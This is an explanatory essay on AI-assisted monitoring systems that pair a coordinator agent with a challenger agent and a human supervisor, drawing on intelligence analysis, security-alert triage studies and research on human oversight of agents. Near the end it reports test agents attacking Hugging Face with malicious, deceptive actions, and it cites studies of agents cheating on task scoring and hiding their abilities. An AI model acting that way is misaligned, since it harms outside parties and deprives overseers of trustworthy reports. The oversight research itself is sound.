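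The history that INSS reviewed proposes another standard, under which the unit succeeds if it makes analysts compete over how to interpret the evidence and state their assumptions clearly, even if its own view proves wrong. This is fair to a devil's advocate, who may not believe the contrary view, but an office could meet the standard without ever improving an assessment. A better record would list each challenge, whether it led to a check or a changed assessment, and whether the change turned out to be an improvement.

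### A method in place of a person

US intelligence also considered appointing devil's advocates after the 1973 war. The attempt failed, and Marchio (2023), in *Instituting Devil’s Advocacy in IC Analysis after the Arab-Israeli War*, traces its influence on later efforts, including structured techniques that any analyst could use. One of the best known is Analysis of Competing Hypotheses (ACH), which Richards Heuer of the CIA devised. It works roughly like this:

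1. The analyst lists all the possible explanations as the columns of a table and the evidence as its rows.
2. The analyst rates how credible and relevant each piece of evidence is.
3. Working along each row, the analyst rates how consistent that evidence is with each explanation.
4. The analyst adds up only the inconsistent ratings. The explanation with the least evidence against it ranks as the most likely.
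5. The analyst checks how much the result depends on a few items, and lists future signs that would change it.

Working along the rows is meant to stop people from collecting support for a favourite theory. But the fourth step ignores useful information. An explanation with four strong points for it and one strong point against it ranks below one with nothing for it and one weak point against it.

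The method also makes it easy to forget how common each explanation is. In the water example, all three signs fit contamination, and they also fit a heat wave combined with a contractor working at night. Both columns would score zero, and the method treats tied explanations as about equally likely. That suggests a 50% chance of contamination, when the corrected estimate was 2.4%.

Mandel, Karvetski and Dhami tested ACH in 2018 with 50 British intelligence analysts, half of whom had just learned the method and had to use it. The analysts judged which of four invented tribes a detained man belonged to. They knew each tribe's share of the population and how common 12 characteristics were in each tribe, so the experimenters could calculate the correct probabilities.

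| Average result | With ACH | Without ACH |
|---|---|---|
| Total of the four probabilities (should be 100%) | 177% | 154% |
| Error in each probability | 26 points | 21 points |
| Correlation between ratings of the evidence and its real usefulness | 0.68 | 0.17 |

The first two differences favour the analysts without ACH but could be due to chance. The third is large. ACH helped analysts recognise which evidence was useful, but their estimates were no better. Dhami, Belton and Mandel (2019) reanalysed the same experiment and found that analysts using ACH were less likely to use the tribes' population shares. This helps explain the result but doesn't independently confirm it.

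Simple arithmetic worked better. Adjusting each analyst's four probabilities to total 100% cut the average error from 23 points to 15. Averaging the adjusted estimates of all 50 analysts cut it to 9, and averaging those of just three analysts gave much of that benefit. Some of the gain came from averaging itself, which also reduced the error of random numbers. But averaging the analysts' estimates also ranked the tribes by likelihood more accurately, which averaging random numbers did not do.

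Real evidence is rarely so precise. Karvetski and Mandel (2020), in *Coherence of probability judgments from uncertain evidence*, therefore gave 227 Canadian graduates six cases in which a graffiti suspect was either a gang member or a street artist. The evidence came from two informants with reliability grades and a background check that used words such as "likely". The cases had no known right answer, so the experiment measured whether people's judgements were consistent with one another and with their own interpretation of the evidence. ACH gave no advantage, and people using it tended to treat evidence that favoured neither explanation as if it supported one.

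Karvetski and Mandel also describe an experiment in which ACH users counted two perfectly correlated clues as independent evidence, and did so more when the overlap was easier to see. The coordinator in the water example made the same mistake with low chlorine and vomiting.

Hanauer and Connell believe that structured techniques could have helped Israeli analysts. They cite a RAND study which found that US reports using such techniques considered a wider range of outcomes. The trials don't refute this, because they supplied the possible explanations in advance and didn't test whether ACH helps people think of new ones. Their results are still a good reason not to use ACH scores as probabilities in a monitoring system.

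### Who must answer a challenge, and by when?

Neither a person nor a method is much use if the people in charge can leave the result unread. Hanauer and Connell write that the first known request from a senior commander for a sceptical look at Gaza came in the early hours of October 7, sixteen days after the unit's first note. The head of Aman's research division says he had also drafted an urgent warning to the prime minister, which he planned to send after the holiday. Like the Gaza Division's discussion, the warning came too late because nobody had chosen its date based on how soon an attack could happen.

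It was also unclear whose job it was to act. In his petition, the Gaza Division's intelligence officer says that warning of war was not his division's responsibility. The military replies that he led the collection, analysis and distribution of intelligence. The two sides were still arguing in court in 2026.

A monitoring system can settle both questions in advance. The coordinator should answer a challenge first, since it wrote the assessment. If it rejects a serious challenge or misses the deadline, the system should escalate the dispute to a named supervisor with the power to order a check. The deadline should depend on how quickly the harm could arrive and how long useful precautions take. In the water example, it might be an hour. For the note of September 21, even a one-week deadline would have required a reply at least nine days before the attack.

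If the challenger objects to 50 drafts a day and each reply takes ten minutes, the supervisor would need more than eight hours a day to reply to them all. The coordinator therefore has to handle most objections, and the challenger needs to flag the few that deserve a human answer. The challenger's past record would help the supervisor decide how much weight to give those.

Whoever answers a challenge must also be free to reject it, or the system will get its own Team B. But they should give a reason and name the evidence that would change their mind. An Israeli general could have replied in September that Hamas was benefiting from calm, and that he would reconsider if its commanders went underground while its fighters switched on Israeli SIM cards. On the night of October 6, officers could then have compared the signs with that list instead of finding a separate explanation for each one.

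## How much does the arrangement reduce what the human must read, and what does it miss?

Together, a coordinator and a challenger can cut thousands of alerts a day to the few dozen that a person has time to read. They also discard some real alerts, and in most systems nobody looks at those again. The best evidence on both points comes from security operations centres, the teams that watch an organisation's computers for attacks.

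### Between two and eleven seconds per alert

In *True Attacks, Attack Attempts, or Benign Triggers?*, Yang, Chen and colleagues analysed 115 million network alerts that one such centre received between 2018 and 2022. The centre, which has nine staff and protects a US supercomputing facility, received between 24,000 and 134,000 alerts a day. If all nine had spent eight hours a day only reading alerts, they would have had 11 seconds for each on the quietest days and 2 seconds on the busiest. From 2020, software handled some of the alerts automatically.

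Only 0.01% of the alerts were connected with successful attacks. At least 27% came from failed attacks, and 49% were "benign triggers", in which a rule correctly matched something with a legitimate explanation. For example, an alert may correctly flag an outdated version of Java that the organisation has decided to keep. Published false-alarm rates differ so much partly because some count such alerts as false and others don't. Analysts in one interview study put the rate near 99%, while industry reports put it at 40% to 45%.

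Even 0.01% of 115 million is about 11,600 alerts, and the centre recorded only 11 successful attacks in those years. Missing one alert doesn't always mean missing the attack, because one attack can set off many alerts. In November 2021, for example, an intruder took over a database server, and the server's attempts to log in to other machines produced 1,069 alerts of a single type. But even perfect triage would have missed 4 of the 11 attacks, because network alerts could not have revealed them.

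### Ten real alerts in ten thousand

Suppose a centre receives 10,000 alerts a day, of which 10 are real. A coordinator triages them and passes on 95% of the real alerts and 1% of the false ones. A challenger then checks the alerts that were passed on and removes 80% of the false ones and 5% of the real ones. *SherAgent* (2026) reports that analysts need 10 to 20 minutes to investigate a serious alert, so the table uses 15.

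| | Real | False | Total to read | Time needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All alerts | 10 | 9,990 | 10,000 | 2,500 hours |
| After triage | 9.5 | 99.9 | 109 | 27 hours |
| After the challenger | 9.0 | 20.0 | 29 | 7 hours |

Triage correctly dismisses 99% of the false alerts, but 91% of the alerts it passes on are still false because false alerts far outnumber real ones. The survey *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (2026) credits Stefan Axelsson with showing that this low base rate of real alerts limits even very accurate detectors.

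Triage also misses one real alert every two days. But without triage, a team with 27 hours a day available could read only 109 of the 10,000 alerts. If it picked them at random, it would find a real one only about every nine days.

The challenger is harder to judge because its value depends on how much time the team has. It loses almost half a real alert a day, which nearly doubles the total losses to about one a day. If the team has time to read all 109 items, the challenger saves 20 hours of work but loses a real alert every two days. If the team has only seven hours, enough for about 29 items, the challenger is well worth having. Its 29 items include 9 real alerts, while 29 chosen at random from the 109 would include 2.5 on average. The challenger may also help people recognize real alerts, because it raises the share of real items from 9% to 31%, and research cited in *A Controlled Experiment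 on the Impact of Intrusion Detection False Alarm Rate* (2023) suggests that people tend to detect attacks less well when attacks are rarer.

### CORTEX: fewer false alarms, unknown misses

*CORTEX* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2025) tested a system that has specialists and a coordinating agent but no challenger. One agent reads each alert and decides which of seven playbooks apply. A specialist for each one then queries the company's records. The specialist for impossible travel, for example, looks for activity in two places more than 500 miles apart with too little time for the journey. A final agent combines the findings and escalates the alert if any playbook calls for it.

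Escalating on any single finding is cautious, but the playbooks' false alarms add up, just as the specialists' uncaught errors did in Banu's model.

The test used records of investigations from working security centres. CORTEX had a false-positive rate of 14.2%, compared with 24.9% for a single agent with the same tools. It also used nearly six times as many tokens and took 152 seconds per alert instead of 45. These are the developers' own figures, and four of the seven authors work for a security company, Fluency Security. A rate of 14.2% would be far too high for the centre in the example above, where it would leave about 1,400 false items a day, but the investigations in the test may have been harder than routine alerts.

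The main results give CORTEX's F1 score for alerts that needed action, which was 0.78, but not the share of these real alerts that it missed. F1 combines the share of real alerts that a system catches with the share of its escalations that are real. A score of 0.78 means CORTEX caught at least 64% of the real alerts, so it could have missed up to 36%. The definition of the false-positive rate is also unclear. Wei and colleagues describe it as computed on the alerts that the system judged harmless, but mistakes among those would be missed attacks rather than false alarms.

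### Investigations that stop too soon

In *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents*, Tsegai, Kantchelian and colleagues (2026) focus mainly on misses. They built their test, ALERT-BENCH, from four days of recorded network activity containing a known attack. An agent receives one alert and must search the records itself before dismissing or escalating the alert. Of the 1,247 alerts in the sample, 225 belonged to the attack.

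The first tests covered five ways of running a single agent, all with GPT-4.1. The simplest, which ran up to three searches and then decided, did best but still missed 40.4% of the attack alerts. The worst missed 70.2%. Three kinds of failure were common in the logs.

The agents treated empty searches as evidence that an alert was harmless, even though a search of the wrong hour or the wrong machine comes back empty whether or not there is an attack. When none of their searches had returned a record, four of the five methods dismissed at least 88% of attack alerts. The simplest method dismissed 80%, compared with 28% when at least one search had found something.

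Agents also made their decisions worse overall by reviewing them. One review method corrected 16 wrong decisions but made 79 right ones wrong, and another corrected 25 but made 132 wrong. In most of the first method's reversals, the agent had found no new records and only reinterpreted those it already had.

The agents searched about as much before dismissing an alert as before escalating one, and in four of the five methods they had found fewer records when they dismissed it. Dismissals ought to get more work, because a wrong dismissal may mean that nobody ever looks at the attack, while a wrong escalation wastes a few minutes of an analyst's time.

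### A challenger and a judge

Tsegai and colleagues designed AIDA to avoid these failures. An investigator gathers evidence and commits to a verdict. A challenger sees the verdict and the evidence but not the investigator's reasoning, and either points to evidence against the verdict or names what is missing. A judge then decides or asks for another round. To dismiss an alert, the judge needs either positive evidence that the activity was harmless or a reasonably complete investigation, and a search that finds nothing counts as a gap.

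In one case the investigator concluded that seven logins to an email account within three minutes were an attack. The challenger pointed out that all seven had succeeded and had come from a single address inside the network, as happens when a mail program keeps reconnecting. The judge correctly dismissed the alert.

AIDA missed 7 of the 225 attack alerts (3.1%) and wrongly escalated 12 of the 1,022 harmless ones (1.2%). It sent 18.4% of all alerts to analysts, and 95% of those belonged to attacks. That share is high partly because nearly one in five alerts in the sample belonged to an attack. If only 10 in 10,000 did, AIDA would send analysts about 10 attack alerts and 117 harmless ones at the same error rates, so only 8% would belong to attacks. At 11 cents per alert, processing 10,000 alerts a day would cost about $1,100 a day.

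The sample was also easier than it looks, because two detection rules about failed web requests produced 220 of the 225 attack alerts and none of the harmless ones. A filter that escalated every alert from those two rules and dismissed the rest would have beaten AIDA, catching 220 attack alerts with no false alarms. Nobody in a real centre would know in advance which rules to pick, but the test is still weak evidence about subtle attacks. AIDA missed four of the five alerts that came from other stages of the attack. It did well on a second recording, where it caught 19 of 20 attack alerts.

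Tsegai and colleagues tested which roles mattered by removing some and running the system on 300 alerts, 54 of which came from the attack. These counts are calculated from their published percentages.

| Roles | Attacks caught | False alarms | Tokens per alert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Investigator alone | 50 | 5 | 6,737 |
| Investigator, with the challenger deciding | 51 | 9 | 14,589 |
| Investigator and judge | 52 | 4 | 15,383 |
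| All three | 50 | 1 | 36,988 |

Adding the challenger to the investigator and judge removed three of four false alarms and lost two of 52 real ones, close to the 80% and 5% in the worked example. The numbers are too small for the difference to be statistically significant, and adding the challenger more than doubled the cost. Letting the challenger make the decision raised false alarms to nine.

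Most of AIDA's advantage over the simpler methods seems to come from the investigator, which on its own caught 50 of the 54 attacks using less than a fifth of the tokens. In the full test, the judge overruled the investigator 31 times, and all 31 cases were false alarms. AIDA's challenger examines dismissals, unlike the one in the worked example, but it didn't catch any missed attacks.

Tsegai and colleagues tested GPT-4.1, which dates from April 2025, but not the strongest models of late 2026. The choice of model matters, and size is not the only factor. AIDA did as well with Qwen3.5 9B, a small open model, as with GPT-4.1, but it caught only 9% of the attacks with Llama 3.1 8B.

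### What fell 85-fold, and what fell 12-fold

Some published reductions are much larger. *Constrained Process Maps for Multi-Agent Generative AI Workflows* (Joshi and Rudow, 2026) reports up to 85 times less human review. Agents judged 112 chatbot exchanges about self-harm as safe or unsafe. A single agent referred an average of 17.2 exchanges to a person. In the multi-agent system, a first reviewer that was uncertain passed the case to a risk or legal agent instead, and an average of 0.2 exchanges reached a person.

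Each version ran five times, so an average of 0.2 referrals means one exchange across all five runs. If there had been two, the reduction would have been about 43-fold. Two other versions, which took several votes from each agent, referred an average of 2.6 and 4.2 exchanges, reductions of roughly sevenfold and fourfold. The average number of unsafe exchanges that passed as safe rose from 0.2 to 1.0, out of 44. That increase could be chance, but one would expect an increase when fewer doubtful cases reach a person. The comparison is with another AI agent on a small test set, so it doesn't show how much work a compliance department would save.

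The telecom operator's figure measures the human work needed to write one detection rule. InfoQ's *Multi-Agent AI for Production Security Operations*, written by an engineer who built the system, reports a 12-fold cut, from three hours to 15 minutes. The operator measured this internally against its earlier system, and also found that attacks were detected and dealt with about 40% faster. The article doesn't report how many alerts people have to read.

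The agents had written more than 80 rules. According to the article, nobody would have written those rules before, so the operator took on about 20 hours of extra work in exchange for wider coverage. The operator therefore did not save 220 hours, the total for 80 rules at 2 hours 45 minutes each. Each new rule can also produce new alerts.

To save money, the system runs a simple statistical filter on the data before using any language model, and drops everything that doesn't look unusual enough. The article gives no estimate of how many attacks the filter drops. CNCF's *Why cloud native belongs at the heart of agentic AI* (2026) describes what appears to be the same system, at Orange Innovation, as still in development in June 2026, with its rollout under way.

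### Attacks that never become alerts

Triage covers only the alerts that detection rules raise. When a rule produces too many false alarms, analysts usually add an exclusion, which stops the rule from firing in certain circumstances. *The Exclusion Ratchet* (Dhananjeyan and Kumaran, 2026) traced these exclusions through nine years of changes to SigmaHQ, a large public collection of detection rules. The maintainers added exclusions 1,642 times and withdrew them 304 times, a ratio of 5.4 to 1. The paper estimates that 86.7% of exclusions are still in force three years after they are added.

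In one case, a rule that detects programs reading Windows' stored passwords raised false alarms about a legitimate Windows program. A maintainer reasonably added that program to a list of exceptions. Removing an exception later requires somebody to remember why it was there, and nobody has that job. Exceptions lasted just as long on rules that were the only ones in the collection for a particular attack technique as they did on other rules.

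Attackers without special privileges could exploit 64.1% of the exclusions that depend on a program's location or name by giving their program the right filename. A monitoring system whose agents keep records of which past events were harmless could develop similar blind spots, so each record should have an expiry date.

### Searching the discards

In the worked example, triage dismisses about 9,890 alerts a day, including on average one real alert every two days. If analysts checked 200 of the dismissed alerts at random each day, they would find a real one about once every 100 days. At 15 minutes each, those checks would take 50 hours of analysts' time a day, nearly twice as long as reading everything that triage passed.

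The challenger's discards are a much better place to look for lost alerts than the items that triage dismisses. The challenger removes about 80 items a day, and roughly one in 170 is real, compared with one in 20,000 of triage's dismissals. Checking 20 of the challenger's discards a day would take five hours and find a lost alert about every eight or nine days.

The ALERT-BENCH results suggest which of the remaining dismissals a human should check. Dismissals made after every search came back empty were about 21% of all dismissals but contained 35% of the missed attacks. If the same pattern held in the worked example, drawing all 200 checks from that group would find a lost alert about once every 58 days.

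Disagreement between methods is a stronger sign that an attack alert was missed. Of the 91 attack alerts that the simplest method missed, 65 had been escalated by at least one of the other four. At least one method had also escalated 143 of the 1,022 harmless alerts. If the same proportions held in the worked example, the 200 checks would be drawn from about 1,400 disputed alerts and would find a missed attack alert about every 20 days. The drawback is that several methods must run on every alert.

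Another approach is to combine weak signals before dismissing any of them. Roelofs et al. (2024) tested a model that pools alerts from many sources in a company with more than 50,000 employees. The model detected all 592 attacks and raised two false alarms. The data come from one company, but they support matching findings before applying a threshold, as in the water example.

In Baidu's system, described in *REFINE* (Chen, Long and Wang, 2026), a program revises an agent's instructions until the agent misses no threats in a set of 100 past alerts. Once the agent is in use, people check a sample of the alerts it has closed, and a single missed threat starts a new round of revision. On later alerts of four kinds, the agent missed no threats in three but caught only 80.7% in the fourth. An agent with a perfect record on past alerts can therefore still miss later threats, and where real threats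 are as rare as in the worked example, random checks could take months to reveal the problem.

Planting test cases measures the miss rate much sooner. *SAIBERSOC* (2020) describes a method for injecting synthetic attacks into a security centre's data and scoring whether analysts correctly identify the attacker, the victims and the steps of the attack. Suppose the centre in the example plants 20 attacks a day for 30 days, and triage misses 30 of the 600. The centre can then estimate that triage's true miss rate for such attacks is between roughly 3% and 7%.

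The planted attacks should enter as raw activity, not as finished alerts, so that they also test the detection rules and their exclusions. A program can remove the ones that triage passes on before they reach an analyst, or leave a few in to test the analysts too. However, people can plant only the kinds of attack they have thought of. Random checks of real dismissals are slow, but they can reveal something nobody expected.

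### Ten thousand novels in six days

Sometimes even the part that matters is too long for people to read. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes how two researchers from METR, an AI evaluation group, and one from Redwood Research studied the records at OpenAI over six days.

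The researchers had about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long, and 1.2 million entries from a message board. Semafor compared the length of the transcripts to that of 10,000 typical novels. The researchers gave most of the reading to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol. The agents used about $400,000 worth of computing, which OpenAI supplied free.

The agents' analysis was often unreliable. One agent left a large amount of data out of a chart, and the researchers did not notice for some time. Another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. The agents also tended to adopt the viewpoint of whichever agent they were reading about. In one case, an analysis agent failed to make clear that an action was malicious and deceptive. A second agent, reviewing the same behaviour, suggested that the first might have overstated the concern. Both ran on the same model, so the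 second agent may have repeated the first one's bias.

The agents also produced more analysis than the researchers had time to read. It ran to well over a thousand pages and often did not highlight the most important findings. The agents searched the full set of transcripts for twelve particular kinds of behaviour, and for three of these searches the researchers did not have time to read much of the results.

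The researchers read selected passages themselves and checked some results against facts they could establish independently. They asked OpenAI for the true times of 20 actions and found their estimates accurate to within seconds or a few minutes. To see whether they had all the relevant transcripts, they picked 100 messages at random and had an agent look for the author of each. In their early set of about 285 transcripts, they could trace only 3 of the 15 messages about the attack to an author. OpenAI later supplied about 1,200 transcripts, some of which they already had. With the larger set, the agent traced 93 of the 100 messages to the exact action that produced them and another six to a likely author.

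A sample of 15 was enough there because most of the material was missing. A sample that size would almost certainly miss one lost alert among 20,000. METR thinks that a reasonable person with enough time would have avoided most of the agents' mistakes, but that an investigation like this would have been impossible in six days without the agents.

*How reliably can AI audit AI?* (Hall and Thompson, 2026) measured how well newer models find misbehaviour in agents' logs that people had already labelled. With the false-alarm rate set at 5%, the best models caught nearly all cases of agents cheating on a task's scoring and about 80% of cases of agents hiding their abilities. At that rate, 10,000 logs with 10 bad ones would produce about 500 false alarms.

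Hall and Thompson conclude that such auditors are more useful for estimating how common misbehaviour is than for catching every case. If an auditor catches 80% of bad logs, wrongly flags 5% of innocent ones, and flags 8% of all logs, then about 4% of all logs are bad. The flagged 8% consists of 3.2% that are bad and 4.8% that are innocent. A company could use this estimate to tell whether misbehaviour was becoming more common, even though more than half of the flagged logs would be innocent.

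## Can the human really pause, inspect and redirect?

Cutting 10,000 alerts to 29 helps only if the supervisor can do something about the 29. The design lets the supervisor pause the work, inspect the evidence and redirect the agents, all of which engineers can build with fairly ordinary software. But people use these controls less well than its designers assume. They seldom watch agents at work, and when they check a result, they often check the wrong thing and end up confident anyway.

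### What a pause has to stop

Suppose the city's system proposes at 10:00 that residents of the eastern district boil their water, and the supervisor presses pause. The pause must stop anything that affects the outside world, such as sending the notice or changing the chlorine dose. But the specialists should keep reading their sources and reporting, because a supervisor who has paused over one strange login will want to hear about a second. A separate button that freezes every agent is still useful if an intruder has taken over the agents themselves.

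Reid and colleagues recommend that reviewers be able to stop one agent, pause a workflow, remove an agent's access to its tools, cancel pending actions, and switch to manual working. Without these options, reviewers can approve the system's work but can't really intervene in it.

The pause also has to stop whatever carries out the action. Jarmak (2026), in *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, distinguishes an advisory review, which can record a rejection without preventing the action, from a gate, which blocks it. In the city, the program that sends text messages should check for the supervisor's approval before every send, without relying on the coordinator to report it.

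Only a named person should be able to release the pause, because silence shouldn't count as consent. If the supervisor doesn't answer within a set time, the system should ring a deputy, because a health warning shouldn't go unanswered all day.

A checkpoint has to come before the step that nobody can undo. Once 40,000 phones have received the notice, the human can object but can't take it back. Being able to watch doesn't help much either. Reid and colleagues mention a director of alignment at Meta who watched an AI agent delete all her emails.

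People seem to take well-placed checkpoints seriously. Tang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents*, observed people supervising an agent that used websites designed to mislead visitors. When the agent asked participants to confirm an action, such as placing an order, they almost always examined it. They were frustrated that the agent had already chosen between several suitable products without asking. The coordinator in the water example made a similar choice when it treated the three signs as independent. A checkpoint for every such choice would be exhausting, but the request for approval could list the two or three choices that affected the result most.

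Reid and colleagues would also set a maximum number of reviews per person. Above that limit, the system would have to slow down, pause its low-priority agents or bring in more reviewers.

### Restarting from a saved state

After a pause, somebody usually has to correct a mistake and resume the work. If the supervisor discovers that the challenger's weather search failed, the system can go back to the point just before the challenge and run the rest again with a working search, without repeating the specialists' work.

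*COCO* (Liang, Gan and colleagues, 2025) automates this for teams of agents. It saves the state of the work and the agent's instructions before each step, and a separate model checks the output. If that model reports an error with enough confidence, the system returns to the saved state, adds the faulty output, an explanation of the error and guidance to the agent's instructions, and repeats the step. Later steps use the new output.

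The average score on four benchmarks rose from 69.9 to 74.4 out of 100 when one small model, Qwen3-8B, did the work and another, Llama-3.1-8B, checked it. Llama gained 5.5 points when Qwen checked its work but only 0.4 when it checked its own, although Qwen did about equally well with either checker. The benchmarks covered mathematics, general knowledge, programming and writing, so the results don't show how well restarts work in monitoring. An AI checker also triggered every restart, and a human supervisor would have to notice the error before triggering one.

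Liang and colleagues report that the original run continues while the checker works, and even after the restart begins. They regard this limitation as a waste of computing, but it would matter more in the city's monitoring system. The uncorrected run could reach the sending step first and issue the notice, so a restart there has to cancel the old run.

A restart can also repeat an action. Suppose an agent raises the chlorine dose by 0.3 mg per litre and crashes before recording the change. Its replacement finds no record and raises the dose again. In Jarmak's arrangement, the agent gives each action an identifier and records its intention before acting, and the replacement retries under the same identifier. The pump controller can then detect the repeat and return the earlier result. If the controller can't do that, someone has to find out what happened before the work continues. Writing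 the instruction as "set the dose to 0.5 mg per litre" also helps, because repeating it doesn't raise the dose again.

Finally, a saved state goes out of date. If the supervisor restarts at 14:00 from a state saved at 09:30, the specialists must fetch new readings first. Otherwise the system will assess the water using the morning's readings.

### From a sentence back to its source

The supervisor's summary puts the chance that the water is contaminated at about 1 in 40. Inspecting that claim should take four steps at most:

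1. The sentence leads to the calculation behind it.
2. Each sign in the calculation leads to the specialist's form.
3. The form leads to the original record, such as the pipe sensors' readings.
4. The calculation also leads to the objection about the heat wave, the weather data behind it and the coordinator's reply.

The human's inspection should lead to records of what happened, because an agent's explanation of its own work can be wrong. For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026), Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu interviewed 17 software developers who use AI agents. One estimated that the agent was wrong about its own reasons 10% of the time, and it sounded so confident that the developer couldn't tell when.

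With several agents, the explanation is also scattered over several logs. Reid and colleagues therefore suggest readable handoffs, where every message between agents comes with a short form for the human that lists the sender, receiver, objective, delegated task and relevant context. To test whether people can follow a case, Reid and colleagues would give reviewers a finished one and ask them what happened, what evidence the agents used and where a person could have stepped in.

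Evidence-linked review goes further and picks out the decisions that a person should look at. Sun, Yan and colleagues built a tool for this in *What Did the Agent Actually Do?* (2026). An ordinary program divides the record of an agent's work into pieces of evidence, keeping the original text and location of each. It groups the pieces by what the user asked for, what the agent did and what it told the user. Because the program does this without a language model, its links lead to text that really exists. A language model then reads the result and lists the decisions worth verifying.

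Sun and colleagues tried the tool on 100 real programming sessions in which the user later objected to something the agent had done. Eight models had to find the decision using only the record from before the objection. They pointed to a correct piece of evidence in 34% to 55% of sessions with the plain record, and in 37% to 61% with the tool. Three of the models did worse on long records, averaging 67% on the shortest third of the plain records and 42% on the longest third, where the tool added 11 percentage points.

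In one case study, an agent's checks indicated that its connection to an outside service worked, but the agent had never contacted the service, and every response had come from a saved copy. A water specialist could make the same mistake with a frozen chlorine reading. A supervisor would notice only by following the link to the record and checking its timestamp.

### Changing course while the specialists are working

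At 10:20 the plant's contractors report that none of them logged in at 02:14. The supervisor now wants the agents to investigate a possible intrusion first, but the hospital specialist is halfway through a recount of patients and the network specialist is summarising last week's traffic.

The supervisor's new priority should go into the shared picture with a number, so that everyone can tell which instruction is current. The coordinator then sends each specialist a new task, and each specialist confirms it or reports what it has to finish first. The supervisor needs to see which specialists have confirmed. Somebody also has to keep monitoring the pipes while the specialists investigate the new priority.

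A specialist that misses the message will carry on with its old task. Jarmak describes a worker that behaves correctly given what it knows, because nobody has told it that it lost its authority. The remedy is to attach the current number to every action and have the target refuse old numbers. The pump controller would then reject a dose change that an agent requested under the earlier priority. An action with a current number must still pass the normal checks. The coordinator should keep findings from earlier instructions and note which instruction each came from, because a chlorine reading from 10:15 is still true after the priority changes.

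Redirecting a language model poses a further problem because the new instruction arrives at the end of a long history about the old task. One developer told Dhanorkar and colleagues that redirecting an agent midway didn't get it back on track, so they had to stop it, rewrite the instructions and start again. Another developer also found such corrections unreliable. These are only two people's reports, from interviews held in July and August 2025, and current models may well do better. Restarting a specialist with its saved findings and new instructions would avoid the problem either way.

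People also need to see that redirecting had an effect. In *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work*, Faas, Dargasz and colleagues (2026) followed eight university tutors for three months as they reviewed conversations between an AI learning assistant and 159 students. The tutors wrote comments on how the assistant should have behaved. These comments changed the assistant only once, in the ninth week, because the lecturer wanted to check their quality before using them.

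The tutors found the amount of work manageable, but it was repetitive and they couldn't tell whether it made any difference. They also gave contradictory feedback, because nobody had decided how the assistant should behave. Better software helped with some of this. A filter let them choose more interesting conversations, and a page for sharing odd cases gave them some sense of community, but they still doubted whether the work mattered. Faas and colleagues studied what the job was like for the tutors, but didn't measure how many of the assistant's errors the tutors caught.

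### What people do with these powers

The developers whom Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed put most of their effort into setting limits and agreeing a plan with the agent before it started, and reviewing the result afterwards. They rarely watched it in real time, probably because they gave it small tasks that it finished quickly.

They relied on shortcuts in their reviews. Many treated the plan as a reliable account of what the agent had done, or took passing tests as proof that the code was right. They skimmed, and they trusted the agent more when they knew less about the subject. One gave the same request to two agents and felt safer when the answers agreed, although agents with the same weaknesses can make the same mistake. Twelve of the 17 worked for one company, and all were experienced, so this may be close to the best that people do without help.

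*Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) measured how well such reviews work. In the study, 36 people each worked on six programming tasks with an AI agent. The agent's code was correct in two tasks, failed a visible test in two, and had a defect that the tests didn't catch in the other two. The instructions warned that the tests covered only basic functions.

People missed the silent defect in 43 of 71 cases. In 34 of those 43, they rated their confidence that the solution met all the requirements at 4 or 5 out of 5. When they missed the defect, they were almost as confident as when they fixed it.

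| What people did about the silent defect | Cases, out of 71 |
|---|---|
| Checked something beyond the required test | 65 |
| Checked a risk specific to the task | 40 |
| Produced evidence that revealed the defect | 35 |
| Recognised the defect | 30 |
| Fixed it by this route | 26 |

Two more people fixed the defect in other ways. The largest drop is between the first two rows, where people made an effort but looked in the wrong place. In one task, the agent's code was meant to add up a customer's charges but ignored refunds. Rerunning the supplied example didn't reveal the mistake, but testing a charge followed by an equal refund would have shown it immediately. The water supervisor could also check the wrong thing by relying on a hand test of the chlorine.

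A visible failure made people more careful, but perhaps not for long. People fixed the silent defect in 12 of 24 cases when it came straight after a task with a failed test, but in only 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. This is only a hint that alertness fades quickly, because the second group had just six people and the tasks differed a lot in difficulty.

Tang and colleagues found that supervising an agent can also narrow what people see. They compared people who used the misleading websites themselves with people who supervised an agent using them. Supervisors avoided 10 of the 16 kinds of trick more often, did worse on two, and tied on the other four, which everyone avoided. Yet they reported noticing fewer tricks. Several saw only the product the agent picked, not the alternatives. Eight described switching between the agent's written plan and its actions on the screen,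 and 13 had to guess why it acted as it did.

The supervisors did better partly because they ended the task whenever the agent did something unexpected. This is sensible for shopping, where giving up does almost no harm, but it works less well for contaminated water, where stopping the response is itself risky.

### Does supervising agents make people worse at it?

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that people become less able to oversee agents over time. Agents produce more than a person can follow, so the person starts approving work without reading it. The agents also take over the work that used to keep the person's skills fresh. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge called this an irony of automation in 1983, because the human is left with the rare and difficult cases and is now least prepared for them. Mitchell and colleagues add that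 companies may use people's approvals to train the next version of the system. If tired reviewers approve whatever reads smoothly, training will favour smooth reports over careful ones.

People learned to use search engines sensibly and might learn to use agents sensibly too, but a search engine leaves the person to act on the results, while an agent acts itself. Better explanations would help only readers with enough attention left to question them. Better-trained models might need less supervision, but if people prefer agreeable answers, training on their preferences won't necessarily produce models that need less.

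The argument is plausible, and the evidence supports parts of it. In the programming study, the most skilled programmers fixed 57% of the silent defects, the middle group 39% and beginners 17%. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference. This suggests that a good supervisor needs to be able to do the underlying work, although the top group had only seven people and the bottom group six. The study doesn't show that supervising agents erodes the skill. None of these studies of agent supervision tested the same people repeatedly over months or years, which would be necessary to show that. Mitchell and colleagues present the training loop as a risk and don't claim that anyone has measured it.

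Researchers have proposed several remedies, most of them untested on people who supervise agents.

| Remedy | Evidence so far |
|---|---|
| Link each important decision to its evidence | Most of the eight AI models that Sun and colleagues tested did better; no test with human reviewers |
| Make handoffs between agents readable | Reid and colleagues recommend it but report no test |
| Have reviewers do some ordinary cases without AI | Reid and colleagues and Mitchell and colleagues recommend it but report no test |
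| Plant known errors and count how many reviewers catch | Dissanayake and colleagues' defects revealed misses that confidence ratings hid; no test of whether planting errors keeps people alert |

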